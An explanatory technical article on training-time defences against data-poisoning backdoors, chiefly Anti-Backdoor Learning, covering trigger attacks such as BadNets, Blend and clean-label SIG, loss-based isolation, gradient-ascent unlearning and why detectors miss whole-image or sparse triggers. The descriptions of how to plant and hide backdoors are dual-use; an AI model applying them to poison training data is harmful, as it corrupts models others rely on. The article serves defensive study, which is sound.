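# Training-time backdoor defences: isolating suspect samples, gradient ascent, and their limits

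## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender do during training?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, usually by altering some of its training data. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. A trigger can be a small square in the corner of a photograph, a rare word or a style of writing. Many developers train on data from public repositories, contractors or the open web, so an attacker may not need access to the developer's computers.

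*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, dates the first backdoor attacks on deep neural networks to 2017 and the first countermeasures to 2018. In a training-time defence, the person training the model tries to get a clean model from data that may be poisoned. Most of these defences isolate samples on which the model behaves oddly during training. Some then discard those samples, and others use them to push the model away from the backdoor by gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training.

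### How a model learns, and how poison gets in

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer collects samples, each an input paired with a label that names the correct class. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model does on one sample. It equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label, so a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a *p* of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent computes a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on a batch of samples, applies it and moves to the next batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training often runs for dozens of epochs.

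Training does not check whether labels are correct. It adjusts the parameters to fit any pattern that lowers the loss, and a trigger that always appears with the same label is a very reliable pattern.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean images are always dark, and gave the copies a false label, such as 5 for a 1. They tried all 90 pairings of true digit and false label. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's, while at least 99.9% of digits with the bright pixel got the attacker's label. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign, and the network classified 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit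 signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The same trick works on text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "cf This movie is great.", in which the meaningless token "cf" is the trigger. To attack a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, someone would put "cf" in front of some positive reviews and label them negative. A person reading the data might notice a stray "cf", but other triggers in the survey would be much easier to miss, such as exclamation marks in place of full stops or a slightly unusual sentence structure.

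The altered examples are the poisoned samples, and all others are clean samples. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and the target class is the class that a backdoored classifier predicts when the trigger is present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs. An attacker wants a high ASR, but also high clean accuracy, because a developer who checks the model on ordinary data will reject one that performs badly. A defender wants to lower the ASR without losing clean accuracy.

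An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned samples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which introduced the defence of that name (ABL), Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Four reached an ASR of nearly 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) achieved an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system with only about 50 poisoned samples alongside some 600,000 clean ones.

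### Labels and triggers

In the examples above, the attacker also falsified the label. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack, and anyone who compares an image with its label can see the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. The attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class, then after training adds it to images of other classes to activate the backdoor.

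A backdoor is harder to plant when the poisoned samples keep their true labels. The content of the image already accounts for a true label, so the model doesn't have to use the trigger to fit the sample, as it does when the label is false. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, tested this on MNIST, using a faint brightness ramp as the trigger. With the digit 4 as the target class, poisoning 20% of the 4s gave an ASR of 23%, and poisoning 30% gave 67%. Making the ramp stronger at test time raised the 67% to as much as 90%. Barni and colleagues contrast these shares with the 1–4% that sufficed for an earlier attack with false labels. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since their percentages count only the target class, and 30% of the 4s is about 3% of the whole training set. If too many of the 4s carry the ramp, the network relies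 on it and starts to fail on ordinary 4s.

Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defence papers test only dirty-label attacks, so a good published result is often no evidence of how well a defence works against clean-label attacks.

Seven image attacks come up repeatedly in work on training-time defences:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch, sticker or pixel on the image and changes the label.
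- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image and changes the label.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, lays faint sine-wave stripes over images of the target class and keeps their labels.
- Input-aware dynamic triggers come from a generator network that draws a different trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained it so that one image's trigger rarely works on another.
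- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced a year later, bends the whole image with a small, smooth warp and adds no foreign content.
- Low-frequency triggers are smooth patterns without the abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that give most earlier triggers away. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found them by optimisation.
- Adaptive-Blend, by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, puts a random half of a weakened Blend trigger on each poisoned image and leaves half of the triggered images with their correct labels.

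### Who controls what

A threat model sets out what each side can do and what it knows. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who only poison data, those who also tamper with the training procedure, and those who rewrite the parameters of a finished model. Training-time defences deal with the first kind, where the attacker changes the data and the victim trains on it with untouched code. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a typical route, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face and a victim downloads it. Chen and colleagues instead considered an insider on a company's data-collection team and assumed that this person knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data.

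Some of the attacks in the list, namely BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack, were originally designed for an attacker who trains the model and hands it over. Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside as irrelevant for that reason. To test ABL against input-aware triggers, Li and colleagues used the ready-made generator to produce a poisoned dataset and trained a new model on it. The generator had originally been trained together with the classifier, so the data-only version may be weaker than the attack originally reported.

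The defender controls the architecture, the loss and the training schedule, and can examine every sample. They do not know whether any samples are poisoned or, if some are, the poisoning rate, the trigger or the target class.

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the defender also has a small set of samples known to be clean. The defender in *SCR* (2026) has a labelled clean set, while the defender in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) has only the suspect dataset. Abad and colleagues treat a clean set as a standard assumption, whereas *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) calls working without one the most practical setting and an "exceptionally difficult" one. This difference matters when comparing results, because a defender with verified clean data can check the model's behaviour on a suspect sample against its behaviour on clean ones,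 while a defender without it has to infer what is normal from the same data that may be poisoned. A clean set is also hard to build by hand if the trigger might be an invisible warp.

### Before, during and after training

A defence that acts before training examines the data alone. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the frequency content of images, and it caught 98.5% of images carrying the triggers then in use. They then devised a low-frequency trigger to show how an attacker could evade it. A defence that acts after training starts from a finished model. The defender may prune neurons, fine-tune the model on clean samples or try to reconstruct the trigger. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 5% work before training or combine stages.

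The line between defending before training and defending during it is blurry. Some methods train a first model on the suspect data and use it to flag unusual samples, then remove those samples and train again from scratch. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* presents HARVEY, a method of this type, as a training-time defence, which is reasonable because the defender must control both the data and the training run. Other methods keep every sample. *TimeGuard* (2026), which concerns forecasting models, describes the usual approach during training as reducing the influence of samples that may be poisoned.

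A defender who acts during training mainly gains evidence. The dataset contains the poisoned samples, and the defender can track the model's loss on each sample from one epoch to the next. Someone who downloads a finished model has neither the samples nor their loss history, and must look for a behaviour whose trigger could be almost anything. The defender can also stop the backdoor from forming, or remove the poisoned samples and retrain, whereas a later repair has to undo something already built into the parameters.

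The defender has to run the defence on every untrusted dataset, including those that turn out to be clean, and Li and colleagues warn that removing suspect samples from a clean dataset may discard a lot of valuable data. The approach doesn't help people who only receive models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between a developer who fine-tunes on third-party data and a recipient who has only the parameters.

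### Two tasks in one loss

Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. Let $\mathcal{D}_c$ be the clean samples and $\mathcal{D}_b$ the poisoned ones, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss. The total loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{clean task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]}_{\text{backdoor task}}$$

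where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the samples in that set. (Strictly, each average needs a weight equal to its set's share of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 1% the backdoor task has a weight of one hundredth.) Ordinary training lowers the whole sum, and so the model learns both tasks. A defender who knew which samples belonged to $\mathcal{D}_b$ could simply drop the second term. ABL estimates part of $\mathcal{D}_b$ from samples whose loss is unusually low early in training, then reverses the sign of the second term by gradient ascent.

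One can split any dataset in two and add up the losses, so a defence also needs a measurable difference in how the model handles the two parts. There is good reason to expect one, because the clean task involves learning what cats have in common across thousands of different pictures, while the backdoor task can be as simple as linking one pattern to one label. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. Qi and colleagues describe the typical backdoor as a shortcut that ignores the image's real content.

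Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to disrupt this separation. Half of its triggered training images keep their true labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label and the model must also use the image's content. The backdoor is weaker as a result. On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images and no defence, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 76.5%, against 89.0% for plain Blend.

All these examples involve classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list and have one loss per sample. An autoregressive language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it, and has a separate loss for every token during training. Its backdoor doesn't need a target class, and the harmful part may be a few tokens in a long, otherwise ordinary reply.

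## How are suspect samples isolated during training?

ABL has to find some of the poisoned samples before it can unlearn a backdoor. Its first stage ranks the training samples by loss and isolates those with the lowest loss.

### The gap in training loss

The method began with the observation that classifiers learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a classifier normally on each version. Because they knew which samples were poisoned, they could plot the average loss on poisoned and clean samples separately. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples in the first few epochs. For six of them, including BadNets, Blend and the input-aware attack, it was almost zero after two epochs. SIG and two attacks that target the model's internal features took longer. With BadNets,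 a higher poisoning rate made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster.

They attribute the gap to the simplicity of the backdoor task. They also argue that an attacker can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn will either fail more often or need more poisoned samples.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why a defence can't simply stop at about the fifth epoch, delete the samples with the lowest loss and train on the rest. First, the curves show averages, so some individual poisoned samples can still have a high loss and be missed by the filter. Second, a few poisoned samples may be enough for the attack to work. The input-aware attack can succeed with 50 or 100, as can Trojan, whose trigger is a pattern computed to activate chosen neurons strongly. If 5,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, a filter that caught 98% of them would still leave 100.

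If the defender waits until after about epoch 20 to isolate samples, the model has also fitted many of the clean samples, so their losses are low too. The defender therefore needs a way to keep the losses of clean samples from falling as low as those of poisoned samples.

### Local gradient ascent

ABL does this by changing the loss function for the first stage of training. Local gradient ascent (LGA) minimises

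$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole training set, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss as before and $\gamma$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Above the threshold, a sample's loss enters the average unchanged and training lowers it as usual. Below the threshold it enters with a minus sign, and training raises it.

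Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Since the loss is −log *p*, this corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, on the label. Training pushes the model to become about 61% sure of each label and then pushes back if it becomes any surer. Three samples show the effect:

| Loss | Probability on the label | Loss − γ | Term in the LGA loss | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
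| 2.0 | 0.14 | +1.5 | +2.0 | lowers the loss |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | +0.1 | +0.6 | lowers the loss |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | −0.2 | −0.3 | raises the loss |

In the last row, minimising the term of −0.3 makes it more negative by raising the underlying loss from 0.3 towards 0.5. The ascent is "local" because it stops at $\gamma$. The gradient ascent in ABL's unlearning stage has no such limit.

### Why do poisoned samples still rank lowest?

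The method pushes the most suspicious of the three samples, the one with a loss of 0.3, back towards the others. This can seem self-defeating at first, because if the push worked perfectly, every sample would end up with a loss of 0.5 and the ranking would be useless.

In practice, LGA constrains clean samples much better than poisoned ones. According to Li and colleagues, the loss on poisoned samples drops so fast that they escape the constraint. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), who reuse the LGA loss in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, similarly report that samples whose loss falls slowly get trapped around the threshold, while the others stay away from it. When Li and colleagues tracked both groups under a BadNets attack, the ascent prevented the clean loss from converging, which opened a gap between clean and poisoned samples.

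The shape of the cross-entropy loss may partly explain why the ascent doesn't bring the poisoned samples back up. The slope of the loss with respect to the label's raw score, before the classifier converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the label. That is about 0.39 at the threshold loss of 0.5, but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. When a poisoned sample's loss falls quickly almost to zero, the push back up is therefore some forty times weaker than at the threshold. A clean sample's loss falls slowly, so the reversal acts on it while the push is still strong. This is a deduction from the formula. Li and colleagues offer only the difference in speed as an explanation.

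If the threshold $\gamma$ is too small, the loss on clean samples can fall nearly as low as the loss on poisoned ones, but if it is too large, the model has trouble learning the clean task. At $\gamma$ = 1.5, for example, the reversal begins as soon as the model gives the label a probability above 0.22. Li and colleagues tried 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Larger values widened the gap between clean and poisoned losses, but the losses fluctuated more at 1.5, which they warn could make training unstable. They chose 0.5 because most attacks quickly drive the poisoned loss below it.

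### The flooding loss

A very similar device already existed for another purpose. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, wanted to reduce overfitting, where a model keeps fitting its training data more closely while getting worse on new data. Their flooding loss replaces the training loss $J$ with

$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

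where $b$ is the "flood level". Above $b$ this is simply $J$. Below $b$ it equals $2b - J$, so minimising it raises $J$, and the training loss hovers around $b$ without reaching zero.

For a single sample, flooding and LGA give the same update if $b = \gamma$. With both set to 0.5, a sample with a loss of 0.3 contributes 0.7 under flooding and −0.3 under LGA, but gradient descent depends only on how these values change with the loss, and both fall by 0.1 when the loss rises by 0.1. The methods differ in practice because Ishida and colleagues apply the flooding formula to the average loss of a batch. The three samples in the table average 0.97, so flooding at 0.5 would lower the loss on the whole batch, including the sample at 0.3.

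Li and colleagues replaced LGA with flooding at a level of 0.5 and tested it against four attacks. The two methods gave similar protection, with LGA slightly better against Blend and the input-aware attack. If Li and colleagues applied flooding to batch averages, as its inventors did, the result suggests that ABL mainly needs to keep the overall training loss away from zero and that treating each sample separately adds little. However, their flooding formula uses the loss of a single sample. In that form, flooding is the same as LGA, and the small differences would be due to chance. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, includes a version of ABL, *defense.abl*, that lets the user choose either method.

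They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly uncertain labels, and isolated the samples the model was most confident about. This worked much worse against Trojan, Blend and the input-aware attack, possibly because the model was about as confident on clean samples as on poisoned ones.

### Settings and precision

ABL trains for 100 epochs and uses the LGA loss for the first 20. After those 20 epochs, it ranks all the training samples by loss and places the lowest 1% in the suspect set, which for CIFAR-10 means 500 images. In the code that Li and colleagues released, isolation is a separate program that saves the suspect set and the partly trained model, which has already learned the backdoor. Isolation took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, where a full training run took about 40 minutes. The timing of the switch seems to matter fairly little. Against four attacks,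 switching at epoch 10, 30 or 40 instead of 20 changed the final ASR by at most seven percentage points.

The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper reports the precision of the suspect set (the share of isolated samples that are poisoned) for a BadNets attack with a 10% poisoning rate. Setting the loss threshold $\gamma$ to 0 turns off gradient ascent, because cross-entropy is never negative and so the sign of the loss never flips.

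| Dataset | Precision without ascent (γ = 0) | Precision with γ = 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset (12 classes of photographs) | 21% | 100% |

If the suspects were chosen at random, 10% would be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, about 130 of the 500 suspects isolated using ordinary training were poisoned, compared with all 500 using LGA.

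The improvement is large, but the test is an easy one for LGA. BadNets is among the attacks that models learn fastest. Both columns come from epoch 20, around when the researchers say clean losses have already become low, so a plain filter at epoch 5 might have done better than 26%. The benefit also depends on the dataset, since plain ranking was already right 89% of the time on the traffic signs.

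ABL can also miss most of the poisoned images even when its precision is high. If CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, a suspect set of 500 images, all of them poisoned, leaves 4,500 in the supposedly clean portion. Deleting the suspects would therefore achieve little, and ABL uses them for unlearning instead.

### Detectors that examine representations

Li and colleagues compared ABL's isolation with activation clustering and spectral signatures, two detectors from 2018 that don't use the loss. A neural network processes an image in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers from a late layer are the image's representation, and they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space. Both methods train a model on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then look for an odd group of points within each class.

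Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network uses different features to assign clean and poisoned samples to the same class. It classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the stop sign's features plus the sticker. Their method takes the last hidden layer's outputs for every sample in a class, reduces them to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with *k*-means, which groups nearby points.

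The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the model without a cluster and then classify the removed samples. The retrained model mostly assigns clean samples to their labelled class and falsely labelled samples to the class they came from. In most of the poisoned digit classes, 90–98% of the removed samples were assigned to their original class. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters needs less computation. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 15/85.

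With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean MNIST digits with almost 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method was 100% accurate on traffic signs with a Post-it-like trigger and on film reviews that ended in the made-up signature "travelerthehorse".

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced, replace the clusters with a score. For each class, the method subtracts the average representation from every point and finds $v$, the direction in which the points spread out most. The score of sample $i$ is

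$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its representation and $\bar{R}$ is the class average. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes one and a half times that many with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch.

This works if the poisoned group lies far enough from the clean group to determine the direction of greatest spread. Tran and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

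$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ are the averages of the two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% about 24.5σ. A smaller group has to stand further off because it adds less to the overall spread. On CIFAR-10, with single pixels, X shapes and L shapes as triggers, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the ASR after retraining was still only 2.0%.

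The spectral check is still in use, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes much the same score, but it is known to be weak when the poison is sparse. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a one-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 125 poisoned images and got an attack success rate of 63%. With between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, the spectral check deleted clean images and failed to remove the backdoor, and the retrained model had a higher attack success rate than one with no defence. They found that clean data often vary little in the direction that separates them from the poison, so the check misses the poison because it scores images along the direction of greatest spread.

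### Why did these detectors miss whole-image triggers?

Li and colleagues had each method pick out 1% of CIFAR-10 as suspect. Both detectors were precise against BadNets and Trojan but poor against the input-aware attack, Blend, SIG and CL (a clean-label attack that combines a small grid with noise over the image). ABL had the highest precision against all six. The comparison suits ABL, which needs only a small, pure suspect set. The detectors were designed to remove nearly all the poison, which precision on 1% of the data doesn't measure.

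Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image produce confusing representations, with no identifiable cluster or direction. This fits the detectors' original tests, which used small, local marks. But it explains little about the mechanism, and the four attacks probably defeat the detectors in different ways.

The input-aware attack gives each image its own trigger, so there may be no single direction for the spectral check to find. Hayase and colleagues describe a simple version of this problem, in which an attacker used one pixel as the trigger for half of the poisoned images and a different pixel for the other half. Most of the poisoned images escaped the spectral check, even when there were 500 of them.

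With SIG and CL, the labels may matter more than the area of the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues think their clusters separate because poisoned samples still resemble their original class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class. In a clean-label attack, the original and target classes are the same. Their retraining test would also tend to pass such a cluster as clean, because the new model would give the samples the label they already have. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar failure for spectral signatures, using poisoned images that look like normal members of the target class. The researchers ran the detector on only the target class, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

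Small triggers can also be hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that another clustering defence failed against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 because the two groups of representations overlapped. In all these cases, detection depends on whether the trigger moves the poisoned samples far enough, and in a consistent enough direction, from the rest of their class.

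### What the isolation stage assumes

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because nothing else distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. The two detectors assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in representation space. ABL avoids that assumption, but its isolation stage needs several others:

- The loss falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and enough of the gap remains at epoch 20 to rank them.
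- The dataset contains poisoned samples, and considerably more of them than the isolation rate. ABL isolates the lowest 1% whatever the data, so on a clean dataset every suspect would be a clean sample.
- Few clean samples are as easy to learn as the poisoned ones. Very plain or repeated images could also have a very low loss.
- A threshold and a switching epoch fixed in advance will suit an attack about which the defender knows nothing.
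- Losses are comparable across the dataset. Chen, Wu and Zhou object that classes differ in their average loss and that some poisoned samples keep a high one.
- The attacker hasn't designed the poisoned samples to keep their loss high. Li and colleagues accept that such an attack could get around the threshold, but in 2021 they knew of no way to build one without control over the training procedure.
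- Each sample has a single loss, which reflects how well the model has learned the attacker's chosen output.

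## How does gradient ascent unlearn a backdoor, and what does it cost?

ABL's second stage uses the suspect samples to break the link the model has already learned between the trigger and the target class. It must do this while most of the poisoned samples remain in the training data.

### The unlearning objective

Li and colleagues call this stage global gradient ascent (GGA). Let $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ be the suspect set and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ the rest of the data. GGA minimises

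$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$$

This is the two-task loss with the suspects in place of the poisoned samples and the sign of their term reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the suspects' labels. Each term is an average over its own set, so on CIFAR-10 the 500 suspects together have the same weight as the 49,500 retained images, and each suspect has 99 times the weight of a retained image.

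According to the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues isolated the suspects at epoch 20, then trained for 60 more epochs on the full dataset to recover the clean accuracy that the first stage had held back. They used the GGA loss only in the last 20 epochs, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each update) of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate. Their description does not make clear whether the model kept training on the retained images during those last epochs. When Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) reran ABL for comparison in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, they first fine-tuned on the remaining data and then, as a separate step, ran gradient ascent on the suspects for five epochs. If the steps are separate, only the low learning rate and the short duration protect clean accuracy during the ascent.

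### Why can 1% of the data be enough?

Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor is easy to break because it ties the trigger to one particular class. A calculation for the last layer of a network shows how this could work. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class $y$ as $z_y = w_y \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the image's representation and $w_y$ holds the parameters for that class. One step of ascent on a suspect $x_i$ changes the target-class score of any other image $x$ by

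$$\Delta z_y(x) = -\eta\,(1-p_i)\; h(x_i)\cdot h(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the suspect's label. The product $h(x_i)\cdot h(x)$ is large when the network represents the two images similarly. Poisoned images with the same trigger should overlap strongly, because a backdoored network responds strongly to that trigger. A step taken on one suspect then also lowers the target-class score of the poisoned images that ABL missed, and of any triggered image the model meets later. The rest of the picture varies from one suspect to the next, so its effects partly cancel out over 500 images, while the effects of the trigger add up.

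Having a single target class also helps, because gradient ascent on every suspect then lowers the same score. If the attacker used several target classes, ABL would need suspects from each. If each image had its own trigger, the poisoned images could have less in common, and unlearning could be less effective.

According to the formula, gradient ascent also harms clean images of the target class by lowering their scores, because they share ordinary features with the suspects. The calculation is a simplification, since it holds the representations fixed while real training changes every layer.

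If training on the retained data continues during the ascent, the poisoned images that isolation missed keep reinforcing the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, they make up about 9% of the retained set. When the model gives the target label the same probability on both groups, the missed images raise the target-class score about one eleventh as strongly as ascent on the suspects lowers it.

### Ascent starts slowly and has no natural end

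The cross-entropy loss on a sample with label $y$ can be written in terms of the logits as $\ell = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

Descent settles by itself because the slope on the label's logit shrinks as the label's probability *p* rises. Ascent starts where descent finished, on the same weak slope that may help poisoned samples escape LGA. At *p* = 0.999, the slope's size is only 0.001. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a main reason why ascent has a limited effect on data that a model has memorised well. As *p* falls, the slope grows to 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. It approaches 1 instead of returning to zero, so ascent does not settle by itself.

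An idealised case shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose there are only two classes and small, plain gradient steps act directly on the logits. Lowering the label's probability from 0.999 to 0.5 then takes about 127 times as many steps as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.001, so the probability barely moves for a long time and then collapses. Real networks and optimisers will not follow these numbers, but the same slope of the loss drives their updates.

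The loss has no ceiling either, because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero (*Unlearners Can Lie*, 2026). The loss is 4.6 at a probability of one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million, and lowering the probability further always increases it. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proved that if ascent drives the loss of a standard multilayer network to infinity, the logits also grow without limit. So do the final layer's weights, provided that the outputs of the layer before it stay bounded. Without that condition, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem covers pure ascent that goes on forever, which no defender would run. But in experiments on language models, Garg and colleagues found that weights grew excessively even when they combined ascent with descent on retained data.

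The objective therefore doesn't stop the updates once the backdoor is gone, so the defender has to choose a learning rate and a number of epochs that weaken the backdoor without damaging the rest of the model. A common precaution, which *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses, is to take smaller steps on the data to be forgotten than on the data to be kept. This slows the ascent but doesn't make it stop.

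Ascent also raises the logit of each class other than the attacker's target, in proportion to the probability that class already has. If the model gives a triggered photograph of a ship probabilities of 0.90 for "aeroplane", the attacker's target, 0.08 for "bird" and 0.02 for "ship", the update raises the logit for "bird" four times as much as the one for "ship". The trigger may then still control the prediction but lead to a different wrong class, which *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) calls trigger shifting. The ASR doesn't measure this, because it counts only predictions of the original target class.

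### ABL's results in 2021

Li and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10%. ABL cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy averaged 84.76%. The best of the three rival defences, neural attention distillation, left an average ASR of 20.4% and a clean accuracy of 80.4%, even though it could use a verified clean 5% of the data. The average ASR after ABL was 7.3% on traffic signs and 6.0% on a subset of ImageNet. Later comparisons found ABL much less reliable.

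Three attacks on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR above 15% after ABL: Blend (16.2%), the input-aware attack (18.5%) and a composite attack (29.8%), whose trigger combines ordinary features from existing classes. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate and unlearn because their triggers merge with the background and resemble patterns in clean images. This explanation fits Blend, whose ASR also stayed above 20% on the other two datasets, but fits SIG poorly, since ABL reduced that attack's ASR to 0.09% on CIFAR-10.

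Another of their experiments suggests that the problem with Blend comes partly from the isolated samples, not only from the ascent. They took fully trained backdoored models and used Neural Cleanse, an existing method that reconstructs likely triggers, to make 500 triggered examples from clean images. Ascent on these examples reduced Blend's ASR to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. For Trojan and SIG, clean accuracy fell by 2.4 and 3.6 points.

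On CIFAR-10, a model trained on clean data reached 89.1% clean accuracy, over four points above ABL's average, although Li and colleagues describe the two as nearly the same. ABL did slightly better than the undefended backdoored models, which averaged 83.6%, but this may have little to do with unlearning. ABL's 60 recovery epochs used randomly cropped, flipped and partly masked copies of the images, which usually improves accuracy, while the undefended models were trained without them.

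Very low ASRs may also indicate overcorrection. A network with 89% clean accuracy misclassifies about 11% of ordinary images, or roughly 1% for each wrong class. If the trigger had no effect, the network should still misclassify at least about 1% of triggered images as the target class. ABL left ASRs below 0.1% for four attacks, including both clean-label ones, SIG and CL. Those models may have learned to avoid the target class on triggered images, which is what ascent rewards.

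Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. Without a defence, the four attacks they tested had an attack success rate of 100%.

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

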